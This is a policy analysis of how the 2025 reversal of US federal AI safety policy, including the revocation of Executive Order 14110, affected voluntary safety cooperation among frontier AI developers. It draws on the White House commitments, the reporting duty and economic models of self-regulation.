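# How the 2025 reversal of US federal AI safety policy affected cooperation among AI developers

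## Federal support for developer cooperation before January 2025

The 2025 reversal of United States policy on AI safety began on 20 January, when President Donald Trump, hours after his inauguration, revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor Joe Biden's main order on AI safety. Over the following months, the new administration redirected the federal institute that tested advanced AI models and opposed the safety focus of an international summit in Paris. These changes affected the frontier developers, a small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Although these companies are rivals, most of them had cooperated on safety since 2023, largely by choice and often at the government's invitation. After the reversal, the government did much less to encourage this cooperation, until the White House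 began to bring the companies together again in 2026. These shifts make it possible to ask how far the companies' cooperation had depended on government encouragement.

### Five forms of cooperation

Cooperation among developers means that rival companies take a safety measure together, or that each takes it expecting the others to do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies may be better off if all are careful, but a company that is careful alone may fall behind. The paper names five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence that the others will cooperate, and the remaining four concern what a company stands to gain or lose under each outcome.

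Cooperation covers very different activities, and federal support for them was uneven. A *joint pledge* is an identical public promise by several companies. It requires little of them, since a company can sign without dealing with a rival. *Testing by a common outside body* means developers give one examiner, usually a government institute, access to their models, ideally before release. The companies still deal only with the examiner, but the examiner sees several rivals' models and can hold them to one standard.

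*Sharing of information* takes place between companies, directly or through a go-between. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) distinguishes disclosing safety incidents and near-misses from exchanging methods, such as ways of measuring what a model can do. *Common public messages* are statements or positions that developers present jointly to the public or to lawmakers. *Joint restraint* is an agreement to hold back, for instance by delaying a training run or a release. The same paper lists a "developmental pause", in which companies agree in advance to stop if their models cross safety thresholds. Restraint is probably the hardest of the five to sustain, because whoever breaks the agreement can take the lead while the others wait.

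### The White House commitments

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting. At the companies' request, the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats. On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. That day's fact sheet, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration had consulted twenty other governments about the text of the commitments.

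There are eight commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), looking at weapons development, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias, among other risks;
2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
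3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders or insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that a sound or image came from an AI system;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limits and suitable uses of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
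8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Most of the commitments cover work that a company does alone. Only the one on information sharing mainly concerns dealings between rivals. It required signers to set up or join a forum for shared standards, and leading developers founded such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, the same month. The commitment says the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, but no company promised to share anything specific. The commitments also include no joint restraint, since the companies agreed to test their models but named no result that would oblige them to keep a model back.

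Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023 at an event with the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI is in none of the three groups. The July 2023 group matters most for cooperation among frontier developers, because several of the September signers mainly sold chips, data or business software.

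The scope of the promises changed between the first round, in July 2023, and the second, in September. In July, any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples. It is not obvious whether that frontier was meant to stay fixed. If it was, the promises would soon cover nearly every large new model. If it moved, they covered only a model that took the lead, and a company in second place could have released its next model untested without breaking its word. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the best one the same company has already made. Most of the new signers had nothing near the frontier, so the July wording would have required little of them. The September text is also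 softer in places. For example, information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations.

In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments have no end date and are not tied to a particular president or executive order. OpenAI also published them under its own name in *Moving AI governance forward*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pledges formally stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's order. But the officials who negotiated them had thought of them as temporary. The White House described them in July 2023 as a first step toward binding obligations and in September as a "bridge to government action", so they lose some of their purpose once nobody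 is working toward that action.

The larger weakness was that nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the first announcement, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues likewise concluded that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. They add that much of the wording is too vague to determine what would count as keeping a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of their compliance. In July 2023, the administration offered to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The pledges therefore depended on officials' continued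 attention, which a later administration could withdraw without revoking anything.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only where Congress has passed a law that allows it, so most of this order assigns tasks to the agencies.

Several of those tasks concerned frontier AI safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red-teaming, and to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board with members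 from private companies, universities and government. By July 2024 the agencies had reported completing every 270-day task, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

None of the resulting guidelines bound a developer, but they supported cooperation indirectly by giving rivals a common reference. The 2023 commitments had already named a NIST framework as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt. The AI Safety Institute, which later tested models, was also part of NIST. The administration set it up within days of the order, and as of early 2025 it had mostly worked with frontier companies on evaluations, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

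The binding requirement on developers was a duty to report. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. He directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, was useful in a wide range of contexts, and performed very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered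 even if the product had built-in safeguards.

A company can't be sure before training whether a model will perform that well, though it does know roughly how much computing it plans to use. Until Commerce worked out something better, the duty therefore applied by quantity of computation:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
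- a computing cluster in one data center, with very fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster exactly at the general threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum speed.

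Developers above the threshold had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and what red-teaming had found. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The reporting provisions did not require developers to run particular tests or to let the government run its own, and they gave no agency the power to license a model or stop its release. Testing by a common outside body remained voluntary.

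Companies reported to Commerce confidentially, so the reporting duty did not share information among developers. The duty may have helped a little with the problem of confidence, since each company knew that its competitors faced the same questions, but this is hard to check. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* reported in January 2025 that the public knew little about how these exchanges worked in practice.

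The reporting duty also applied to few models, if any. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) states that no known model had yet crossed 10²⁶ operations. But the duty covered plans for models of that size too, so a company could owe a report well before it had one.

### The unfinished reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a one-time mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were building or planning to build dual-use foundation models. The Bureau needed a formal regulation to collect this information regularly, and it proposed one in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

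The proposal would have required a company to email the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, buying a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, giving the company 30 days to answer them and seven more to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The Bureau estimated that zero to fifteen companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them a total of about 5,000 hours a year.

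That is a light burden for companies of this size. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, still thought the rule was important, for two reasons. First, the Bureau would choose the questions and could ask about topics beyond those listed, whereas the voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when. Second, a company that refused to answer would have faced civil and possibly criminal penalties. Critics on the right objected that Biden was using an emergency defense law for peacetime regulation. Bullock thought this was a fair policy objection but a weak legal argument.

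According to Bullock, no leading developer that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic did ask for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and secure handling of the material. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to keep to standardized questions relevant to national security. Bullock attributed the lack of opposition to the developers' earlier promises to share similar information voluntarily. If he is right, those pledges served roughly their intended purpose as a bridge to government action by making the binding rule easier to accept.

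The Bureau ran out of time to finalize the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and in mid-November AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal. In January, Trump revoked the order on which the rule rested, and days later the White House told officials to review every action agencies had taken under that order. The rule seems to have lapsed then, apparently without being formally withdrawn.

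### The position on 19 January 2025

On Biden's last full day in office, the only federal requirement for developers in this field was a reporting duty based on an executive order. The table lists the main bodies and pledges as of that day. It has no row for joint public messages, because these had depended on occasions such as the July 2023 event rather than on a standing body. The federal government had created nothing to support joint restraint, and in the executive order Biden had promised to stop "unlawful collusion" in the AI market.

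| Date | Body or pledge | State on 19 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House commitments | Sixteen signers; voluntary, with no monitoring |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Industry body for joint safety work |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | In force; most agency tasks complete |
| Autumn 2023 | AI Safety Institute | At work inside NIST; no power to compel testing |
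| January 2024 | Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Binding; carried out through a one-time survey |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary promises to publish plans for severe risks |
| August 2024 | Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary access to major models before and after release |
| September 2024 | Rule for quarterly reporting | Proposed, never final |

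## How government backing can sustain voluntary cooperation

The White House commitments carried no penalties, yet a company that meant to keep them had to spend money on testing, security and reports. It must have expected something in return. Economists and management scholars have studied such bargains for decades, mostly in polluting industries, where outsiders can measure what companies do. Their research and the literature on AI policy suggest four ways a government can make a voluntary pledge worth joining or keeping: it can threaten to legislate, bring the companies together, offer testing expertise and classified information, or lower the legal risk of talking to a rival. A competing explanation is that companies cooperate for their own reasons and would do much the same without the government.

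### The threat of binding rules

A company that expects a costly law may take a cheaper step now if doing so makes the law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this by adapting the theory of how a firm keeps competitors out of its market. In their model, the potential entrants are consumers, who can enter politics to demand regulation. If firms cut pollution voluntarily, consumers gain less from a law, and at some point the gain no longer justifies the effort of campaigning for it.

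The three economists then looked at releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership growth in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. But conservation groups can organize boycotts and damage reputations as well as lobby for laws, so the result fits the competing explanation almost as well.

The threat of legislation also affects how much companies promise. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* models a regulator bargaining with a single polluter that may otherwise face legislation. In the model, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, but how much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on the probability of legislation. If AI developers behave similarly, a government that drops its threat may still get a pledge, but a weaker one.

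### A worked example

Voluntary cooperation is harder to sustain among several firms, because each firm benefits when a law is not passed, whether or not it helped prevent it. In a hypothetical example, four AI developers face a proposed rule that would cost each of them 100. The chance of the rule passing is 40% if none of them signs a safety pledge and 15% if all four do. Each signature lowers the chance by 6.25 percentage points, and keeping the pledge costs each signer 15.

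With no pledge, each firm expects the rule to cost it 40. If all four join, that expected cost falls by 25, to 15. Each firm also pays 15 for the pledge, so its total is 30 and it is 10 better off. But a firm that signs pays 15 and lowers its own expected compliance costs by only 6.25, since most of the benefit goes to its three rivals.

| Expected cost to one firm | Strong threat (40%, or 15% if all join) | Weak threat (5%, or 2% if all join) |
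|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 40 | 5 |
| All four join | 30 | 17 |
| It stays out, the other three join | 21.25 | 2.75 |
| It joins alone | 48.75 | 19.25 |

Under the strong threat, each firm does better by staying out of the pledge, whatever the others do. The pledge therefore fails even though all four firms want it to succeed, a problem economists call free-riding.

Real agreements sometimes survive free-riding, and Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show one way this can happen. They imagine two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target, leaving each with 64. If the firms share the reduction, each earns 96. If one firm makes the whole reduction, it earns 84 and the other still earns 100. The first firm would rather be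 in the other's position, but it keeps making the reduction because 84 is better than 64. Dawson and Segerson extend the result to many firms: in general, some join, the rest free-ride, and the industry still meets its target. The total cost of cutting pollution is higher than under the tax because a few firms make too much of the reduction.

The agreement holds because the threatened tax depends on a fixed target for the whole industry, so one firm's refusal can trigger the tax for everyone. Officials could do the same to the four developers by announcing that the chance of the rule stays at 40% unless all of them sign. A firm that expects the other three to sign then faces an expected cost of 30 if it signs and 40 if it refuses, so it signs. But a firm that expects even one refusal will refuse too, because signing would cost it 15 without lowering the chance of the rule. Each company therefore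 needs some reason to believe that the others will sign.

Now suppose an election cuts the chance of the rule to 5% without a pledge and 2% with one. A joint pledge would then save each firm an expected 3 but still cost it 15, so it would no longer be worthwhile, even with the all-or-nothing condition. Once the chance of the rule without a pledge falls below 15%, no pledge at this price is worthwhile, even one that removes the risk entirely. The firms might still agree on a pledge that costs each of them less than 3, which is the weaker kind we would expect from the single-polluter model.

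The example assumes that firms sign only to prevent a rule, which is doubtful for the Biden years because leading developers did not oppose mandatory reporting. A company may also sign to influence the rule. One motive for voluntary pollution control that Innes and Sam (2008) list is the hope of bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. But that motive also fades when no rule is coming.

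### Convening

Government convening influences what companies expect of one another. Officials circulate one text and set one date, and each company knows that its rivals have the same text and date. Convening also shows which companies have stayed out. In the four-firm example with the strong threat, a firm that stays out avoids spending 15 but gives up 6.25, for a net saving of 8.75. Signing is then the better choice if the embarrassment or lost official goodwill from staying out would outweigh that saving. Under the weak threat, the firm saves 14.25 by staying out, so the same embarrassment may not be enough.

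According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), governments can speed up agreement on safety standards by setting up frameworks for voluntary self-regulation and certification, although self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models. A trade association can also draft a text and set a date, but it cannot offer a regulator's goodwill, and a company that dislikes the text can dismiss it as its competitors' idea.

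A close precedent is Climate Challenge, which the US Department of Energy and representatives of the electric utilities ran from 1995 to 2000 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) compared companies that joined near the start with those that joined later. Early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners more often cooperated symbolically, which the researchers attributed to the different pressures on each group. The organizer of a voluntary program can apparently sign up companies faster than it can change what they do. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signers of the White House commitments also tended to do better at keeping their promises, though the first group included most of the frontier developers, for whom the promises were written.

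### Testing skill, secrets and legal cover

A government can also offer help that a company can't easily buy. Much of what experts know about nuclear weapons is classified, so a developer can't reliably check on its own whether its model reveals something dangerous. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign hackers are trying to steal model weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes policy submissions in which both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for federal agencies that could "rapidly assess any powerful AI system" and for classified intelligence about threats. A company that finds such tests useful will take part without the threat of a law.

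Testing can also help rivals trust each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that customers can't evaluate the safety of a complex AI system and that developers may be overconfident about the safety of their own. Rivals presumably find it just as hard to judge each other's systems, and they have more reason to be suspicious. An examiner who tests several companies' models gives each company some assurance that the others aren't cutting corners. All of this depends on expert staff with security clearances, who can leave quickly and take a long time to replace.

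Legal cover matters for a narrower set of activities. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and a joint decision to delay a product can look like a cartel even if the motive is safety. An official invitation does not make such an agreement lawful, but it records a public purpose and probably makes company lawyers less nervous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists antitrust law among the obstacles to spontaneous coordination by AI developers, along with differing worldviews and the difficulty of building trust between competitors. The antitrust obstacle is greatest for joint restraint and the exchange of sensitive information, and much smaller for a company that signs a public pledge drafted by officials or gives its model to a government tester.

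### When nobody enforces the pledge

The best-known evidence on pledges without enforcement comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, responded in 1989 by launching Responsible Care. All members had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified procedures, but companies decided how much pollution to cut. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for doing badly.

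King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program worked by following 3,606 US chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that facilities must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership had no visible benefit than that it did harm.

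Total toxic emissions in the industry still fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990 because of non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted outside attention to these companies. If so, a pledge can protect its signers from pressure, largely contrary to its sponsors' intent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* contrasts this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The regulator may not fully explain the institute's success, since the nuclear industry also had fewer companies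 and less competition. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. The paper describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start towards a similar institute, with a very long way to go.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that many use outsiders to check compliance. On this view, the pressure need not come from a government.

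In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities did so more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less often when they had a poor record of obeying the law. But they also followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, plausibly because managers who volunteer tend to believe in what they promised, while those who sign under threat mostly want to remove the threat.

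This suggests that threats are good at getting AI companies to sign voluntary agreements, but that inspection is better at getting them to honor those agreements. The comparison is loose because every facility in the study was already bound by law, while frontier developers had little more than a duty to report.

### The companies' own reasons

A developer may have good reasons to be careful even without government involvement. *The Role of Cooperation* names several, including customers who prefer safe products, damage to the developer's reputation, and lawsuits. Employees can also give a developer reason to be careful, since those at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. Security is perhaps the clearest case, because a company whose model weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset. In the four-firm example, a private benefit of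 more than 15 would make a firm keep the pledge at any level of threat.

These incentives have gaps. Customers can't penalize a company for dangers they can't see, and many of the possible victims of an AI accident are not customers. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than the company could pay for, so liability deters the company less than it should. *The Role of Cooperation* asks why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't keep lowering their safety standards to compete. Its most plausible answer is that regulation, liability, market forces and self-regulation together keep even the lowest standards acceptable. These forces were much weaker in AI.

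Reputation is also partly a shared good. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often bears the costs when self-regulation fails. A careless developer can therefore damage the reputation of its careful rivals, which brings back the free-rider problem. A company may also test its models to please its customers, regardless of what its rivals do. Its testing is then weak evidence of whether the companies can cooperate.

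### What each explanation predicts

If companies cooperate mainly because of the threat of rules, then after a government withdraws its support they would probably make fewer and less substantial joint promises. They would also neglect the expensive parts of old ones, especially where outsiders can't see. They would have little reason to renounce a pledge openly when they could quietly neglect it. On this account, the threat can come from any legislature, so a serious bill in a large state could sustain cooperation even while the federal government lost interest.

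If government backing worked mainly by bringing companies together, new joint pledges should stop almost as soon as the government stops doing so, because nobody would be setting a date for companies to agree on them. Existing arrangements could continue for years, although companies would probably revise their own policies in different ways. Joint pledges should resume once someone convenes the companies again, even without threatening them.

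Government testing is likely to depend mainly on whether the testers keep their expertise and their access to secrets. The departure of key staff would matter, but a new name or political slogan would make little difference. The loss of legal cover is likely to reduce the exchange of sensitive information and discussion of joint restraint, but have little effect on public pledges and government testing.

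If companies cooperate for their own reasons, little should change after a reversal. They would keep sharing what helps each of them, such as warnings about hackers, and keep avoiding anything that slows them down. But companies may also continue existing practices for a while out of habit, and a developer that already has a testing team pays less to keep it than it paid to build it. Conduct in the first few months after a reversal is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations. Decisions about new models and new promises are more informative.

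### Other things that changed in 2025

The timing of changes in cooperation among developers can't show whether the 2025 reversal or competition from China caused them. On 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning tasks. Fear of losing to China makes caution look like a greater disadvantage, whatever the White House does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how AI companies directly tied their requests for lighter regulation to this rivalry. The reversal and the rivalry might have different effects, however. Competition from China should make developers less willing to delay a release but, if anything, more willing to cooperate on protecting their models from theft.

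Developers' revenue was also rising fast, which increased the reward for being first but also brought in large business customers who may ask for evidence of safety. The net effect could go either way. The models became more capable, which made outside testing and warnings about misuse more valuable. Yet *The Role of Cooperation* notes that very rapid progress can make development more like a game played once than a repeated one. A company then has less reason to cooperate now in the hope that others will reciprocate later.

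Foreign law mostly had the opposite effect. From August 2025 the European Union placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, so a company might keep a promise it had made in the United States because European law required something similar. An observer in Washington could mistake this for voluntary cooperation. Because fear of China and European law push companies in opposite directions, a record showing no change in 2025 could hide two real effects that cancel out.

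The White House began convening companies again in 2026, which makes some of the other explanations less likely. By then revenue had grown further, models were stronger and European rules were still in place. A steady trend in any of these can't easily explain why a form of cooperation faded in 2025 and revived in 2026. Model capability is the exception, because companies might start to cooperate once their models became dangerous enough to frighten them, whether or not the White House invited them to.

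## The revoked order and the policy that replaced it

### Two executive orders in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148. The new order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the new order's opening section, Trump objects to diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. In the list printed in the Federal Register (2025), Executive Order 14110 takes up one line, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

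The effect of the revocation differed from one measure to the next. Revoking an executive order withdraws instructions to federal agencies, but the reports they have already written still exist, and a final regulation generally stays in force until the agency repeals it. Companies' own promises don't depend on the order.

Three days later, Trump signed an order about AI alone. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179, 2025) made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any such actions, or propose doing so. Until those changes were final,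 they had to grant every exemption the law allowed. The three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

None of this placed a new duty on developers. The law firm King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025) describes the two orders as a rollback but "not complete deregulation", with innovation and dominance now ranking above risk management. The review did create uncertainty, because the order set no deadline for it and did not require the advisers to publish their findings. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) says it was unclear whether even final regulations based partly on Biden's order, such as one restricting exports of AI chips, would survive.

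### The duty that ended

The reporting duty ended immediately. Axios (2025) wrote the next day that the requirement to share safety-test results with the government was "now gone". Companies also no longer had to report very large training runs or computing clusters.

Outsiders know very little about how much information the reporting duty produced. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), one of the few public accounts, reports that by October 2024 companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the computing clusters they owned that were capable of training them. The department did not say how many companies had reported or what it had learned. A month earlier, the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that major AI developers and providers of computing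 power had answered the mandatory survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which ran the survey, called it a pilot.

The secrecy was partly a legal requirement. The Bureau explained in its proposed rule in the Federal Register that the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The Bureau also wrote that its threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Companies nevertheless reported red-team results, which normally require a trained model. Either some company had a larger model it had not yet released, or some companies reported more than the threshold required.

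Trump ended the duty but left the government's power to demand the same information. The Bureau had traced that power to the Defense Production Act and to Executive Order 13603, an older order that Trump did not revoke. Officials could probably have sent developers another survey in February 2025, but the president no longer required them to.

The proposed rule for quarterly reports also remained on the Bureau's spring 2025 agenda, listed at the "final rule stage" months after the revocation (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). This was probably an old entry that nobody had removed. Nothing in the agenda indicated that officials meant to revive the rule, and a proposed rule does not require anyone to report.

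### Work that agencies had finished

Biden's order contained 150 requirements for more than 50 federal bodies, according to *AI tug-of-war* by the law firm Baker McKenzie. By the end of 2024, the Biden administration had reported that agencies had met all their goals except a few due in 2025, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

Trump could not undo this work by revoking the order. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies worked to replace it. The guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, was the most useful part for developers. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the revocation did not directly negate this guidance, which companies widely used as a benchmark. Rival developers therefore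 still had a common reference, although the January review could lead NIST to change it.

### What the revocation left alone

Neither January order mentions the AI Safety Institute. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, noted that the institute had its own legal basis. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were also not on the list. The institute's position was still insecure because Biden had used a national security memorandum in October 2024 to make it the center of the government's work on testing advanced models, and Trump ordered a review of all such memoranda on his first day in office.

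The White House commitments were not on the list either, and the administration never formally withdrew them. They last until regulations on the same issues take effect, so Trump may have kept them formally in force for longer by removing the most likely source of such regulations.

Just before the inauguration, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that Trump would "not honor the voluntary commitments in full" and that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. Honoring the commitments was up to the companies, but the drop in federal pressure was the real change because the commitments had depended on officials' attention.

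In January, Trump also left in place Biden's order on building data centers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported him saying that it sounded like something he would like. He revoked it on 23 July, according to the notes to the federal code published by Counsel Stack.

### Whether the loss mattered

Experts disagreed about the revocation's practical effect, partly because they focused on different parts of the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, likewise told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped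 by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) instead stressed that the move immediately halted important safety and transparency requirements for developers.

The argument about completed tasks holds for guidelines and studies, which remain useful after the instruction to write them is revoked, but not for a reporting duty, which is useful only while companies keep reporting. The duty had covered few models, if any, so the immediate loss was probably small. The later loss could be larger, because the Bureau had expected more companies to exceed its thresholds over the next few years, though it also planned to update the thresholds.

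Reporting was also the only federal safety measure that did not depend on a developer's consent. A company could stay out of the White House commitments, as xAI did, and refuse the institute access to its models, but it would still have had to report once it planned a large enough training run. After 20 January, federal officials had to rely on what each company chose to tell them. This matters for cooperation because careful developers lost one assurance that their least careful rivals were answering the same questions.

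Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House official, told the IAPP that the reversal would embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes around the world. The technology industry had long asked for lighter regulation and argued that it could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily. He called the new situation a "live experiment" to test that argument.

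### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

The administration objected mainly to the burden on companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) described Biden's requirements as unnecessary government control that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, accused Biden of abusing emergency powers to impose red tape on a young industry. Its sister foundation, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), had warned that the reporting rule threatened confidential business information. Anthropic's request for secure handling of its reports suggests that the rule's opponents were not alone in this concern.

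The objection is weak as a complaint about paperwork. The Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to about 333 hours per company if divided among fifteen companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even with only five companies, each would have spent 1,000 hours. The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* reports that large developers had supported Biden's order, while many smaller technology entrepreneurs opposed it. Few of those smaller firms could have afforded a training run large enough to require reporting.

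The administration's opposition to Biden's order makes more sense as a fear of the binding rules that might follow it. In its July 2025 Action Plan, the administration wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". If that was the concern, the administration deliberately removed a threat of regulation that may have encouraged companies to make voluntary promises.

Supporters of the revocation also pointed to China. The investor Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, had warned in 2024 that the United States would "hamstring" itself with regulation while China pressed ahead. But the reporting duty did not require anyone to delay a model. The Bureau had justified it partly as a way to keep the country competitive, saying officials needed to know what companies were building to judge whether the government should stimulate development for national defense. An administration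 worried about China could have kept the reports for that reason.

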